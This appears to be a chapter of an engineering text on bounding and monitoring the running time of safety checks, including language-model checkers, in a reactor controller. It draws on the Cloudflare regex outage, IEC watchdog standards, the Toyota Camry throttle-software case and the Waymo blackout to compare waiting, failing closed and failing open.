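X is the execution time, b is the time of interest, E is the average and k is any positive number. Suppose that 999 of 1,000 runs of the reactor's check take 0.2 seconds and one takes 0.4. For b = 0.5 seconds and k = 1, the inequality only guarantees that fewer than 41 per cent of runs will take 0.5 seconds or more. With k = 10, the figure falls to about 1 in 4,700. Raising k further brings it closer to zero, but only because no recorded run took longer than 0.4 seconds. It would be dangerous to conclude from 1,000 runs that the check will almost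 never take 0.5 seconds, so Toba and colleagues restrict k to avoid underestimating the probability.

The inequality can also overestimate running times when a few runs are very slow. For one component of a driving system, an earlier version of the method estimated the time exceeded once in a thousand runs at about twice the slowest time observed. Toba and colleagues reduce this overestimate by replacing the power with a function that levels off, so a single extreme run counts for less. But no formula can correct for a reactor state that never occurred during the measurements.

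With a time limit in place, underestimating the check's running time only makes the fallback start more often than expected. The safety argument then rests on the 0.5 seconds that the plant allows. If the time limit and fallback work, careful measurement that includes deliberately difficult inputs will often be enough. The stricter static analysis should go to the code that enforces the limit and to the fallback itself, which are usually short enough for it.

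### Why the data matters so much

The effect is clearest in text matching. A controller that checks text, such as commands written by a language model, may search it with regular expressions, a compact notation for patterns. The pattern `.*.*=.*` means "anything, then anything, then an equals sign, then anything". Many matching programs work by backtracking. They match the first "anything" to as much text as possible, and when the rest of the pattern fails, they shorten that match by one character and try again. With two "anythings" in a row, they have to try every way of dividing the text between the two.

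Graham-Cumming (2019), in *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019*, counted the steps needed to match a pattern against different texts. Matching `x=x` takes 23 steps, `x=xx` takes 33, and `x=xxx` takes 45. With twenty x's after the equals sign, it takes 555. These counts fit the formula n² + 7n + 15, where n is the number of x's after the sign, so a thousand of them would take about a million steps. A failed match takes more steps than a successful one because the program has to try every way of dividing the text before it can report failure. Twenty x's with no equals sign take 4,067 steps. Adding a semicolon to the pattern raises the count for the text with twenty x's after the equals sign from 555 to 5,353.

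Rule engines, which apply if-then rules to a set of facts, have a similar problem because their work can grow much faster than the number of facts. A rule about any two active alarms has 45 pairs to check when ten alarms are active and 4,950 when a hundred are. With a hundred alarms, a rule about any three has 161,700 combinations to check. A conclusion can also trigger further rules, so one new fact may start a long chain. The engine is therefore slowest when the plant is in trouble and producing many alarms at once.

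The reactor's two simulations and Takano's program are numerical solvers, which approach an answer in small steps. Takano's program needs more steps when its first guess is poor. A solver may also fail to reach an answer.

The checker whose running time is hardest to predict is probably a reasoning model, a language model that writes out intermediate steps before its verdict. Its running time grows with the length of its output, which isn't known in advance. At 100 tokens per second, a 50-token verdict takes half a second, while 5,000 tokens of reasoning take 50 seconds. An unusual command is likely to prompt more reasoning than a routine one. A token cap limits the output's length but may cut the model off before it gives a verdict, in which case the controller must record "not checked".

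### The Cloudflare outage of 2 July 2019

Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors, and its web application firewall checks each request against a list of rules. On 2 July 2019, one new rule halted traffic worldwide for 27 minutes. Graham-Cumming, who wrote the original version of the firewall, published the company's account.

The rule was a minor change intended to catch cross-site scripting, an attack that plants hostile code in a web page. Part of its expression was the backtracking pattern described above. An engineer merged the change at 13:31 UTC after a colleague had approved it, and the automatic tests passed at 13:37. The tests sent a large collection of requests through the firewall to check whether the rules stopped the right ones, but did not measure processor use. Their total running time had not risen, so the collection evidently contained nothing that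 made the pattern backtrack badly.

The rule went live at 13:42. Other Cloudflare software ran first at a site that only employees used, then with a few customers, and later everywhere. Cloudflare skipped these stages for firewall rules so that it could respond quickly to new attacks, and its distribution system usually delivered a change to every machine within 2.29 seconds. The team had set the rule to "simulate" mode, which recorded matches without stopping any requests, but the firewall still had to run the pattern on real traffic to find the matches. Processor use across the network reached nearly 100 per cent, and visitors saw error pages.

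The first alarm came three minutes later. Some staff suspected an attack, but by 14:00 they had traced the problem to the firewall, and at 14:02 someone proposed switching it off worldwide. Staff then found that they could not log in to their control panel, because it depended on the network that was down. Some had also lost their access because they rarely used the panel. They had to use a bypass that few of them had practised. At 14:07 a team member switched the firewall off, and by 14:09 traffic was back to normal. The team tested the correction in one city before turning the firewall back on at 14:52.

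Cloudflare had once protected against this by limiting the processor time that a pattern could use, but an engineer removed the limit by mistake some weeks earlier, while rewriting the firewall to use less processor time. Graham-Cumming lists the removal among eleven causes, along with the missing test, the slow rollback procedure and a pattern matcher with no guaranteed running time. Afterwards the company restored the limit and inspected all 3,868 rules by hand. It also planned to measure each rule's speed in testing, introduce rules in stages except in emergencies, and change to a different matcher by the end of July.

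The firewall in effect blocked requests, because they waited behind checks that had no working time limit. The team ended the outage by manually failing open, and for 45 minutes requests bypassed that firewall, although Cloudflare's other protections kept running. This was a reasonable trade-off for websites, but an operator who switched off the reactor's check to resume production would be taking a very different risk.

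In a plant, a rule on trial, whose results the controller only logs, uses as much processor time as a rule in force, so it needs its own time limit. Someone cleaning up the code can also accidentally remove a time limit, with no visible effect until a rule runs too long.

### Bounding the work

In 1968, the computer scientist Ken Thompson published a method for matching text patterns that avoids backtracking entirely. It tracks every position in the pattern that the text so far could have reached, and updates them all with each new character. It reads each character only once, so the matching time grows in proportion to the length of the text. The two replacements that Cloudflare considered, re2 and the Rust programming language's matcher, both guarantee this proportional growth. The controller must still reject overlong messages, because the matching time is bounded only if the text length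 is.

Solvers usually have a cap on the number of steps or rounds. Takano's program stops after 30 rounds and compares each point with at most 64 neighbours. With 2,000 points and one initial pass, that allows 31 × 2,000 × 64 = 3,968,000 comparisons, and one of the artificial inputs reached exactly this number. If the program finds a 65th neighbour, it still returns a position but marks the result as not converged, and the vehicle's existing fallback policy takes over. A safety controller should treat a simulation cut short by its cap the same way, because the simulation may have missed a violation by stopping before the temperature peaked.

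A cap on work does not guarantee a short execution time. The Rust version of Takano's program had these caps and still took up to 610.5 milliseconds, six times its period. The designer has to work backwards from the time limit to choose the cap. Suppose each step of the reactor's simulations takes at most 0.05 milliseconds, and everything else in the check takes 20. At the usual 1,000 steps for each of the two simulations, the total is 120 milliseconds. A cap of 3,000 steps each raises the execution time to 320 milliseconds. Under the response-time formula, interruptions by the communication task raise this to 400, and the two messages bring it to 440, which is within the half-second limit. A cap of 4,000 steps each would bring the total to 580, which is over the limit.

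Reserving processor time protects the check from other tasks. On its own processor core, the capped check would respond in 360 milliseconds instead of 440, because the communication task could not interrupt it. Cores often share memory, though, so activity on another core can still slow the check somewhat. On a single core, some real-time schedulers can reserve a fixed share of time for one task. With 80 milliseconds reserved in every 100, the 320 milliseconds of work finish within 420, even with the worst possible timing of the reserved slices. Adding the time for messages brings the total to 460 milliseconds.

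The last remedy is to have fewer rules. Suppose a controller has ten rules, and each overruns in 0.1 per cent of cycles, independently of the others. The chance that at least one overruns in a given cycle is

1 − 0.999¹⁰ = 0.00996,

or about 1 per cent. At one check per second, that is some 860 overruns a day, each of which would start the fallback, and operators will not tolerate a plant that stops so often. To get down to one overrun a month, each of the ten rules could overrun only about once in 26 million cycles, or 300 days of operation.

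Rules are rarely independent. If all ten slow down in the same reactor states, the overall overrun rate may be as low as 0.1 per cent, but the overruns then cluster when the reactor is changing fast, so the lower average is less reassuring than it looks. Running the fastest rules first saves time on bad proposals, because the step-size rule can reject a large jump before either simulation starts. Good proposals still take just as long, because they have to pass every rule.

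With the cap in place, the reactor's designer can set the limit at the full 0.5 seconds. A lower limit, such as 0.3 seconds, would start the fallback slightly earlier, but it would also cut off slow checks that fit within the budget.

### Latency budgets for language models

When a language model proposes a plant's control actions, its delay also counts against the time budget. In *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) derive that budget from the process rather than the model. Where a decision can take tens of seconds, as in batch production, they consider a cloud-hosted model comfortably fast enough. Tightly regulated continuous processes need a model on site or stored answers. Vyas, Gill and colleagues also suggest having the language model adjust targets slowly while conventional controllers handle the fast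 loop.

In the illustrative reactor, the sensor and valve take 3.5 of the 5 usable seconds, which leaves 1.5 seconds for everything else. In Vyas and colleagues' simulated reactor, even the faster model took longer than that for an average call, and whole runs lasted about 43 to 52 seconds. A still faster model could shorten the call, but the designer would have to allow for its slowest response, which averages from a few dozen runs do not show.

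Repeated prompting multiplies the delay, since n attempts take n × (model time + check time). With 2.7 seconds for the model and 0.5 for the check, a 30-second limit allows nine attempts. How many attempts fit depends on the kind of check. In the tutorial, Vyas and colleagues distinguish symbolic checks, which test whether a named valve exists or a step is permitted, from simulations of the plant. Symbolic checks take almost no time and allow many attempts, whereas simulations allow only a few. Detailed feedback, such as which limit the model broke and by how much, helps it correct itself sooner.

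They recommend stopping when the same category of failure repeats, instead of after a fixed number of attempts. Results from the simulated reactor support this. With the cooling valve stuck, the stronger model recovered in every run that needed another attempt, after about two retries on average. The weaker model recovered in none of them. Further retries would probably have repeated the same mistake while the reactor kept heating, and a rule that stopped at the second identical failure would have reached the fallback sooner.

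Neither kind of limit bounds the elapsed time, because a single call can hang. The controller therefore also needs a deadline for the whole exchange, measured from the first detection of the fault and early enough to leave the three seconds the valve needs.

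## Detecting that a check has overrun

The half-second limit protects the reactor only if a timer is still working when the half second is up. A stalled program can't report its own stall, so the timer has to run independently of it. The reactor needs a timer that starts the fallback if the check overruns, and a watchdog on the controller in case the program that enforces the limit also hangs.

### Where the timer sits

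The simplest place for the first timer is inside the check itself:

```
for each step of the simulation:
    if clock − start > 0.5 s:
        return "not checked"
    calculate the next temperature and pressure
```

Reading the clock between steps takes almost no time and detects the most likely overrun, a simulation that needs too many steps. It fails if the program gets stuck within a step, for example while waiting for memory that another task has locked, because it never reaches the next clock reading. A rule that passes its text to a pattern matcher has the same weakness, since the whole search happens inside one call.

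A timer in a separate task, like the one in the repaired program with three results, covers these cases too. But it shares a processor, an operating system and usually a clock with the check. If the operating system crashes, both stop. If a fault makes the clock run at half speed, a half-second timer expires after a full second, but the log shows half a second because its timestamps come from the same clock.

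Most microcontrollers contain a watchdog circuit to detect such failures. Analog Devices' *Improving Industrial Functional Safety Compliance with High Performance Supervisory Circuits* warns against relying on it alone, because it may fail along with the chip. Analog Devices has an interest in this advice because it sells external watchdogs, but the standards support it too. In its guidance on IEC 61511, IEC (2003) adds that an internal watchdog may be unable to monitor the input and output cards or the application program, and recommends adding an external timer.

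In IEC's example, an external timer monitors a square wave from the application program. The program produces the wave by switching one output on and off, using groups of instructions stored far apart in memory. The timer keeps its own output energised as long as the signal changes at least once a second. If the signal stays on or off for longer, for example because the program has hung, the timer switches its output off, which can shut the process down.

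Suppose the reactor controller's main loop repeats every 50 milliseconds and resets an external watchdog with a 200-millisecond timeout. If the controller hangs just before starting the fallback, the watchdog adds 200 milliseconds to the five-second budget.

### Kinds of watchdog and their coverage

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, limits how much credit a designer may claim for each kind of watchdog. It expresses the credit as diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous failures that a diagnostic detects. In an earlier part of the same series, Analog Devices reproduces the limits from the 2010 edition, for failures of the program sequence and of the processor's clock:

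| Measure | Program sequence | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| Watchdog with its own clock | Low | Low |
| Watchdog with its own clock and a time window | Medium | High |
| Monitoring of the sequence alone | Medium | Medium |
| Timing monitor that is itself tested | Medium | Medium |
| Monitoring of timing and sequence together | High | High |

Analog Devices takes "low" to mean 60 to 90 per cent, "medium" 90 to 99 and "high" at least 99. A simple watchdog may therefore miss up to 40 out of 100 dangerous failures, but the combined kind should miss no more than one. The table has no row for a timer inside the supervised task.

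A simple watchdog trips only if a reset comes too late. Suppose a memory fault traps the reactor's program in a short loop that contains the reset instruction but none of the control work. The loop resets the watchdog every 2 milliseconds, so the timer never expires. A windowed watchdog also trips if a reset comes too early. If it accepts resets only between 40 and 200 milliseconds after the last one, the loop's first early reset trips it.

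The window has to apply to the main loop, which repeats at a steady rate, not the check. The step-size rule can reject a proposal within a few milliseconds, while a slow simulation can legitimately take 440 ms, so a window wide enough for both would detect very few faults.

Even a windowed watchdog misses a program that skips a step but keeps to its schedule. If the reactor's loop no longer reads the thermometer and still waits for its next 50-millisecond slot, every reset arrives on time. Sequence monitoring addresses this by having each step leave a mark:

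```
every 50 ms:
    trail = empty
    read the measurements;            add "A" to trail
    look for the check's answer;      add "B" to trail
    compare the time with the limit;  add "C" to trail
    set the valve output;             add "D" to trail
    if trail is "ABCD":
        reset the watchdog
```

The first line matters because a full trail left over from the previous cycle would pass the test even if no step had run. The position of the marks also matters, because a mark at the start of a step proves only that the step began. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety of Electrical/Electronic/Programmable Electronic Safety-Related Systems* (2009), which reprints the part of IEC 61508 that describes these techniques, states for three of the five kinds that the programmer must place the checking or triggering points correctly. Sequence monitoring alone is rated no higher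 than "medium", since a program can perform the right steps in the right order and still be far too slow.

The row for a tested timing monitor deals with a watchdog that has itself failed. The controller tests the watchdog at start-up and refuses to start if it does not work. The test is less reassuring in a plant that runs for a year between starts, because the watchdog could have failed the day after it.

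Some watchdog chips also set the processor a small calculation. With the MAX42500 from Analog Devices, the processor reads an eight-bit number, shifts it by one place, fills the gap with a bit calculated from the old number, and returns the result within the time window. The sequence goes through all 255 non-zero values before repeating, so a program stuck on one answer soon fails the check. Analog Devices argues that this can detect more than the combined kind, because it shows that the processor can still calculate. However, a routine that only answers the chip would pass every time even if the rest of the program had stopped, so passing doesn't show that the processor has done its control work.

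The third edition of the part of the standard that contains the table is expected in early 2027, according to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. Genorma's *IEC 61508-2 ED3* reports that voting closed on 13 November 2026. The new edition adds requirements for the diagnostics themselves. According to Analog Devices' *Are Your Diagnostics Really Part of the Safety Function?*, a diagnostic must be developed with rigour no more than one grade below that of the safety function it monitors.

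This makes it important to decide what counts as a diagnostic. Analog Devices treats a device as part of the safety function, rather than a diagnostic, if the function needs it in normal operation, when nothing has failed. A voltage monitor that holds a circuit in its safe state while the power comes up is part of the safety function, because the voltage is low at every start. By the same test, the timer on the reactor's check is part of the safety function, because the check can overrun with all the equipment working if the reactor is in a state that needs a long simulation. The controller's watchdog acts only after something has broken, so it is a diagnostic and could have the lower grade.

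### How industrial controllers react

A programmable logic controller usually has a watchdog for each task, with settings that the engineer can change. On ABB controllers, a new task starts with a cycle time of 10 milliseconds, a watchdog time of 20 and a sensitivity of 1. The sensitivity determines how many overlong cycles it takes to trip the watchdog. ABB's examples work out as follows:

| Processing time | Sensitivity | Result |
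|---|---|---|
| 6 ms | 1 | The task finishes within its cycle |
| 12 ms | 1 | The task misses its cycle, but the watchdog does not trip |
| 24 ms | 1 | The watchdog trips after one cycle |
| 24 ms | 3 | The watchdog trips after three cycles |
| The task never runs again | 1 | A second watchdog trips after 40 ms |

A controller can run late indefinitely without an alarm. With the default setting for missed cycles, the 12-millisecond task runs every 20 milliseconds instead of every 10, so an engineer who calculated a response time from the configured cycle would be wrong by a factor of two.

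The last row covers tasks that never start, which the ordinary watchdog cannot detect because it measures how long a task runs. ABB's "omitted cycle watchdog" tests whether the task has run within twice its cycle time or twice its watchdog time, whichever is longer. It works only if the engineer has also switched on the ordinary watchdog.

A task's watchdog can also trip because of other tasks. In another of ABB's examples, a task needs 30 milliseconds of processing every 50 and has a watchdog time of 50, while a more urgent task takes 6 milliseconds out of every 10. The response-time formula gives 30 + 8 × 6 = 78 milliseconds for the slower task, so its watchdog trips even though its program is working correctly. An engineer who sees the alarm might spend days looking for the fault in the wrong program.

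On Phoenix Contact's PLCnext controllers, the watchdog timer starts when a task is ready to run, so time spent waiting to run counts toward the limit. According to PLCnext's *Tasks and Watchdogs*, if the task has not finished in time, the controller reports a watchdog error and stops all tasks. If the engineer has provided a special task for this event, the controller runs it next. The controller then updates all outputs, closes the input and output drivers and goes into the STOP state.

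The special task is the engineer's last chance to choose the output values. Without it, the update presumably sends whatever the stopped programs last wrote, which for the reactor could be a valve position that no check has approved. The watchdog can't monitor this type of task, so the special task should set the outputs and end, without a loop or a call to another computer. PLCnext also warns that if the execution time is close to the watchdog time on a busy processor, an online operation by an engineer may trip the watchdog.

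Certified safety controllers leave less to the engineer. Siemens' *Programming Guideline Safety for SIMATIC S7-1200/1500* (2021) requires the cycle time to exceed the execution time of the safety program, or the processor goes to STOP. More urgent tasks can still interrupt the safety program unless the engineer changes the priorities. Beckhoff's *TwinCAT Safety PLC* (2017) describes safety software that runs on an approved industrial PC, with a watchdog time that can be set between 1 millisecond and 60 seconds. Beckhoff specifies a fault response no longer than the watchdog time, so a careless setting of 60 seconds would allow a delay six times the reactor's ten seconds.

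The safe state of Beckhoff's product is always "switched off", and the manual restricts the product to applications where this is safe. In the reactor, that again depends on the coolant valve opening without a signal.

Some suppliers also design their safety languages to prevent programs from hanging. IEC describes one that left out the FOR, WHILE and REPEAT statements because they can cause endless loops. The reactor's simulations repeat a step thousands of times, so they could not run in such a language. They can run on an ordinary computer while the safety controller measures the time and decides whether to release the command. The timer is then in the part of the system that is hardest to stall.

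### Late messages on a safety fieldbus

If the controller and the valve communicate over a network, the valve's electronics need their own way to detect that the controller has stopped sending messages. A fieldbus is a network that connects controllers to sensors and actuators, and a safety fieldbus adds a protocol that detects lost, late, repeated or corrupted messages. PROFIsafe is one such protocol, used on PROFIBUS and PROFINET networks, and Beckhoff uses another, Safety over EtherCAT.

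PROFIsafe treats the network as a "black channel": its safety does not depend on the cables, switches and ordinary controllers between the two end devices, so only the end devices need safety certification. Both ends keep a running message number, and each message has a checksum that also covers the number and the addresses. The receiver restarts a watchdog whenever a valid message with a new number arrives. If the watchdog expires first, an output device ignores the last command and applies a preset fail-safe value. If sensor readings stop arriving, the controller uses a fail-safe value instead.

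Suppose the reactor's controller sends the valve a numbered message every 50 milliseconds, and the valve's watchdog time is 200 milliseconds. The controller hangs after message 118, but its network card keeps resending it. The valve's electronics require message 119 next, so they reject the repeats and apply the fail-safe value 200 milliseconds after they first received 118.

The fail-safe value is usually zero. This stops a motor, but it shuts a coolant valve if the signal sets the valve's position. The engineer has to configure the output and the valve together so that a zero signal produces full flow.

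A safety fieldbus detects late messages but can miss a late check. If the checking task stops while the communication program is still running, the program can put the old 40 per cent position into messages 119, 120 and 121, each on time and with a correct checksum. The valve would then hold 40 per cent for hours.

### A watchdog that misses a dead task

A watchdog has the same weakness if the wrong part of the program resets it. Most controllers have a timer interrupt, a signal that makes the processor suspend its work at regular intervals and run a short routine. The routine runs very punctually, so it looks like a good place for the reset:

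```
on every timer interrupt:
    reset the watchdog
```

As long as the interrupt works, it keeps resetting the watchdog, even if the checking task has crashed or the main loop is waiting for an answer that will never come. The watchdog therefore detects a failure of the interrupt and little else. A windowed watchdog would not help, because the resets come at regular intervals.

The best-known example comes from a lawsuit about a 2005 Toyota Camry that crashed in Oklahoma. Michael Barr, a software engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, had spent about 18 months with other engineers examining Toyota's throttle-control code. According to Barr's *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, a timer interrupt reset the watchdog, which could never detect the death of most of the program's 24 tasks. EDN's *Toyotas killer firmware* adds that even when an overloaded processor prevented the resets, the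 controller could malfunction for up to 1.5 seconds before the watchdog restarted it.

Barr's slides list what happened when each task died, based on vehicle tests and analysis of the code. The watchdog detected one of the 24 deaths. Other mechanisms, such as a second chip that monitored the main processor, responded to eight more, in some cases only if the driver changed the pressure on a pedal. Each of the remaining 15 deaths went undetected in at least one vehicle test.

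The most important task, which Barr called "Task X", calculated the throttle command and contained all five of the program's fail-safe modes, so its failure disabled them too. In one test, engineers stopped the task while the cruise control was bringing the car back to 68 miles per hour. The car accelerated past 90, and no fail-safe acted for 30 seconds.

The jury found against Toyota, and Safety Research & Strategies (2013) reports that the parties then settled. Whether a dead task caused this crash remained in dispute. NASA had examined the software earlier and found no specific defect that opened the throttle. Barr replied, in a statement reposted by Benjaminson (2014), that NASA had never ruled software out and that his team had found what NASA was looking for.

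A critic in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2016) objected that Barr identified neither evidence of memory corruption in the car nor a specific bug that would have caused it. The critic also argued that the throttle was probably at idle on the exit ramp, because the driver had braked successfully to leave the highway. The article discloses that several car makers hired the critic's company after this review. Barr concedes in his slides that he could not identify the defect with certainty, and explains that restarting the car erases the evidence.

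Engineers killed a task on purpose at the start of the tests, so the results show what happens after a task dies but not how often tasks die on the road. A designer only needs to know what happens after. Barr's description of the watchdog does not depend on what happened on the exit ramp, and he states that Toyota's expert did not rebut it.

The remedy is to make every task report to a supervisor, which resets the watchdog only if all the reports are in:

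```
each task, after finishing its work:
    reported[task] = true

every 50 ms, in the supervisor:
    if every task due in this period has reported:
        reset the watchdog
        clear the reports for the next period
```

Tasks with different cycle times need different deadlines for their reports. Each task must report only after finishing its main work, or it could report while that work is stuck. The reactor's checking task is a special case because an overrun is an expected event with its own time limit, and it should start the fallback without restarting the whole controller. The supervisor should therefore require a report from the task that enforces the limit, and treat a checking task as failed only if it does not respond after the controller has cancelled its work.

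### Approvals that expire at the valve

All these arrangements rely on something upstream to detect the failure and act on it. The strongest arrangement reverses this, so that the valve needs a continuing supply of fresh approvals to stay where it is. A small gate, such as a safety output module next to the valve, accepts a command only together with an approval that contains the command's number, the approved position and an expiry time:

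```
repeat continuously:
    if a message has arrived with a correct checksum
       and a higher number than the last accepted one:
        store its number, position and expiry time
    if the stored expiry time has not passed:
        hold the valve at the stored position
    else:
        move the valve to its fallback position
```

The gate does not have to identify why an approval is missing, because the stored approval expires and the valve moves whether the check overran, the checking task stopped without tripping the watchdog, or someone cut the cable. The communication program that kept sending 40 per cent can't keep the valve there, provided that only a finished check can produce a new approval.

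The expiry time follows from the reactor's schedule. A check starts every second and may take half a second, so an approval has to last 1.5 seconds from the start of its check to cover the time until the next check finishes. If the next check overruns, the old approval expires just as that check reaches its half-second limit. Allowing 0.5 seconds for the sensor, 1.5 for the approval to expire and 3 for the valve stays within the 5-second budget. The earlier calculation from measurement drift allowed an approval to last up to 5 seconds, which is too long here because the valve would not begin to move until the whole budget had been used.

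An absolute expiry time requires the controller's and gate's clocks to match. If the gate's clock is one second behind, it holds every approval one second too long. The gate can avoid this by sending the controller a new number before each check and requiring the same number back with the approval. It then measures the approval's age on its own clock, from the moment it sent the number. This slightly overstates the age, so any error makes the fallback start early. If the controller sets the expiry time instead, the gate should reject any expiry time more than 1.5 seconds ahead, because a faulty controller could otherwise issue an approval that lasts a year.

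If the check rejects a proposed position of 35 per cent, the approval for the present position of 40 per cent soon expires, and the gate starts the fallback although nothing has overrun. To prevent this, the controller has to check both positions each second and renew the approval for the present one if it passes. A check can take up to 440 milliseconds, so two may not fit into half a second on one processor core, and the second check needs its own core.

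The gate can hang too, but it only compares a few numbers and runs no simulation, so an engineer can calculate its worst-case execution time. It still needs an external watchdog that cuts the valve's signal if the gate stops, and a valve that opens when the signal disappears.

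## Choosing between waiting, stopping and letting the command through

If no fresh approval reaches the gate at the valve, the valve moves to its fallback position, so the controller fails closed. This suits a hot vessel whose coolant valve can open fully. But the same controller may handle commands that could safely wait, and a few that should go ahead even if the check is unfinished. The right choice depends mainly on what the process does while the check is pending, and on how the harm from refusing the command compares with the harm it might do unchecked.

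### When waiting is acceptable

A controller that blocks never releases an unchecked command, even if the designer badly misjudged how long the check would take. The designer doesn't have to choose a time limit, and a slow check never causes an unnecessary shutdown. Blocking works well if nothing gets worse during the wait. Before a new batch, for example, the reactor is empty and cold while a program checks the recipe. If the check takes ten minutes instead of one, the batch starts nine minutes late. Even then the controller should raise an alarm after a while, because an operator can't tell a hung check from a slow one.

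The same wait is dangerous during a reaction. In the coolant-pressure example from the time budget, the reactor has about ten seconds after the pressure drops before the reaction runs away. If a check hangs for eleven seconds, it blocks a possibly bad command, but the vessel is lost.

A wait can also harm people outside the system. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to proceed. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) said that the cars wait until an employee has dealt with the request, which usually happens promptly. The first hours of the power cut caused no notable problems, but at about 5 p.m. requests rose well above normal, answers slowed, and some cars stood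 still at dark intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. After more than 96 per cent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. The total includes stops with other causes, such as congestion, so it overstates the effect of the unanswered requests. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so most crossings evidently went well.

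*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's count of 42 reported incidents with driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. One emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a call to Waymo's hotline, mostly on hold. The agency warns that the power cut caused much of the disruption and that city staff did not keep their records for this purpose. The records don't show which of these cars were waiting for a confirmation.

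Each car behaved cautiously, but the power cut made many cars send the same request at once. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. A typical message took 150 to 250 milliseconds to reach them, so the long delays probably came from requests waiting in a queue. A small excess of requests can create a long queue. If the assistants can answer 10 requests a minute and 12 arrive, 110 requests are waiting after 55 minutes, and a car that joins the queue then waits 11 minutes.

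Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" and no apparent software failure in the cars. That fits Waymo's account, but the distinction is less helpful to a designer. If a car waits for an answer without a time limit, the wait depends on how many people are on duty, so the software designer has left a safety decision to whoever plans the staffing.

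Waymo introduced the confirmations as a precaution when it had fewer cars. It has since added an alert for sudden rises in confirmation requests, and it can now mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. Both changes should shorten the queue, but as Waymo describes them, neither limits how long a single car waits.

### When stopping is safe

Failing closed keeps the unchecked command away from the plant and limits the wait. It mainly requires a safe state that the plant can reach without the refused command. Lundteigen (2026), in the university course text *Safety Instrumented Systems*, shows how the safe state differs between industries. An oil and gas facility normally shuts down. Some chemical processes have to continue until a reaction is complete, because stopping halfway could cause a runaway. A nuclear plant must keep its cooling water running, and an aircraft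 has to fly on to an airport. A controller can fail closed in all these cases if its fallback keeps the necessary functions going.

If the fallback is a shutdown, every overrun on a harmless command causes a spurious trip, which is a shutdown that starts when no real danger is present. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips* lists lost production, stress on equipment, hazards during the restart and a loss of confidence in the safety system as consequences. False activation can also be dangerous in itself, as when an airbag inflates during normal driving.

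IEC 61508 classifies spurious trips as safe failures because the equipment normally ends up in its safe state, whereas OREDA, a collection of reliability data from the offshore industry, classifies them as critical because they stop production. For process plants, IEC 61511 requires the specification to include a maximum spurious trip rate for each safety function, according to The Petro Solutions' *What is the Spurious Trip?*. An assessor can therefore ask for this figure and compare it with the expected number of overruns.

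Extra hardware does not easily reduce that number. Suppose one check in 100,000 overruns. At one check per second, this gives about 315 overruns a year. The designer now runs the check on three computers. If all three must pass a proposal, any slow computer starts the fallback, and independent overruns would cause about 945 fallbacks a year. If two passes are enough, the fallback starts only when at least two computers overrun together. With independent overruns, this would happen about

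3 × (1/100,000)² × 31.5 million = 0.01 times a year.

This figure is far too optimistic, because all three computers simulate the same reactor state. Lundteigen and Rausand add a separate term for failures with a common cause, which is usually the largest term for a two-out-of-three arrangement. If the computers share only a tenth of their overruns, about 32 fallbacks a year remain. Three copies of the same program probably share nearly all their overruns. The extra computers help if a processor fails, but a hard input slows all three. Requiring only two passes also weakens the check, because a command that fails on one computer can still go through.

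Frequent trips can lead staff to disable the protection. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, a survey by the German accident insurers, covered 839 people, most of them safety professionals, between 2020 and 2022. On average, they estimated that staff had defeated the safeguards on 27.2 per cent of machines, and on 10 per cent permanently. For the chemical industry, the overall estimate was 22.4 per cent. Staff usually defeat a safeguard when it slows down or prevents a task, most often during troubleshooting. Half of the respondents knew of a case in which a superior was aware that a safeguard had been defeated.

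These are estimates from volunteers, and they concern guards and light barriers rather than software. Still, the differences between safeguards support the explanation. About 45 per cent of respondents said that staff frequently or permanently defeated movable guards, while 15 per cent said so of devices such as light barriers, which DGUV describes as less of a hindrance.

In a safety controller, someone can defeat the check by raising the time limit to an hour or changing a setting to "log only". This needs no tools and leaves no visible sign on the machine. It also lets all 31.5 million commands a year go out unchecked, whereas failing open on overruns would release about 315. A designer who chooses to fail closed should therefore treat a high rate of spurious trips as a safety problem as well as a production problem.

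### When releasing the command is defensible

Failing open makes most sense when refusing the command is more dangerous than carrying it out unchecked. If an operator presses the emergency cooling button, a slow simulation should not stop the water from flowing. Failing open can also be reasonable for commands that can do little harm, such as updating a forecast on the operator's screen.

The need to keep a process running justifies failing open only if nothing else can perform the function in time. An aircraft has to keep flying, but if a simpler controller can fly it, the safety controller can refuse the unchecked command and hand over to that controller.

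Network equipment often favours availability. Microsoft's content filter, as described earlier, lets text through when it can't finish in time. Cisco's *Rule latency thresholding* describes a more elaborate scheme for the company's firewalls. The firewall measures how long it takes to compare each packet, a small unit of network traffic, with groups of rules. An administrator can set a time threshold, a number of consecutive violations and a suspension time. If that many packets in a row exceed the threshold for a group of rules, the firewall stops comparing packets with that group until the suspension ends.

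In Cisco's example, the firewall suspends the rules after five packets in a row take more than 1,000 microseconds each. If the fourth packet is fast enough, the count starts again and the rules stay active. The firewall therefore suspends only rules that are slow repeatedly, for example because someone wrote them in a hurry.

The firewall still checks the slow packets completely. If a rule detects an attack in the fifth one, the firewall drops that packet and then suspends the rule. The firewall therefore waits for the slow packets to be checked but fails open for those that follow, including packets it could have checked quickly. Cisco warns that "uninspected packets could contain attacks." An attacker who knew which packets were slow to check could send five of them to disable a group of rules, and then send the real attack.

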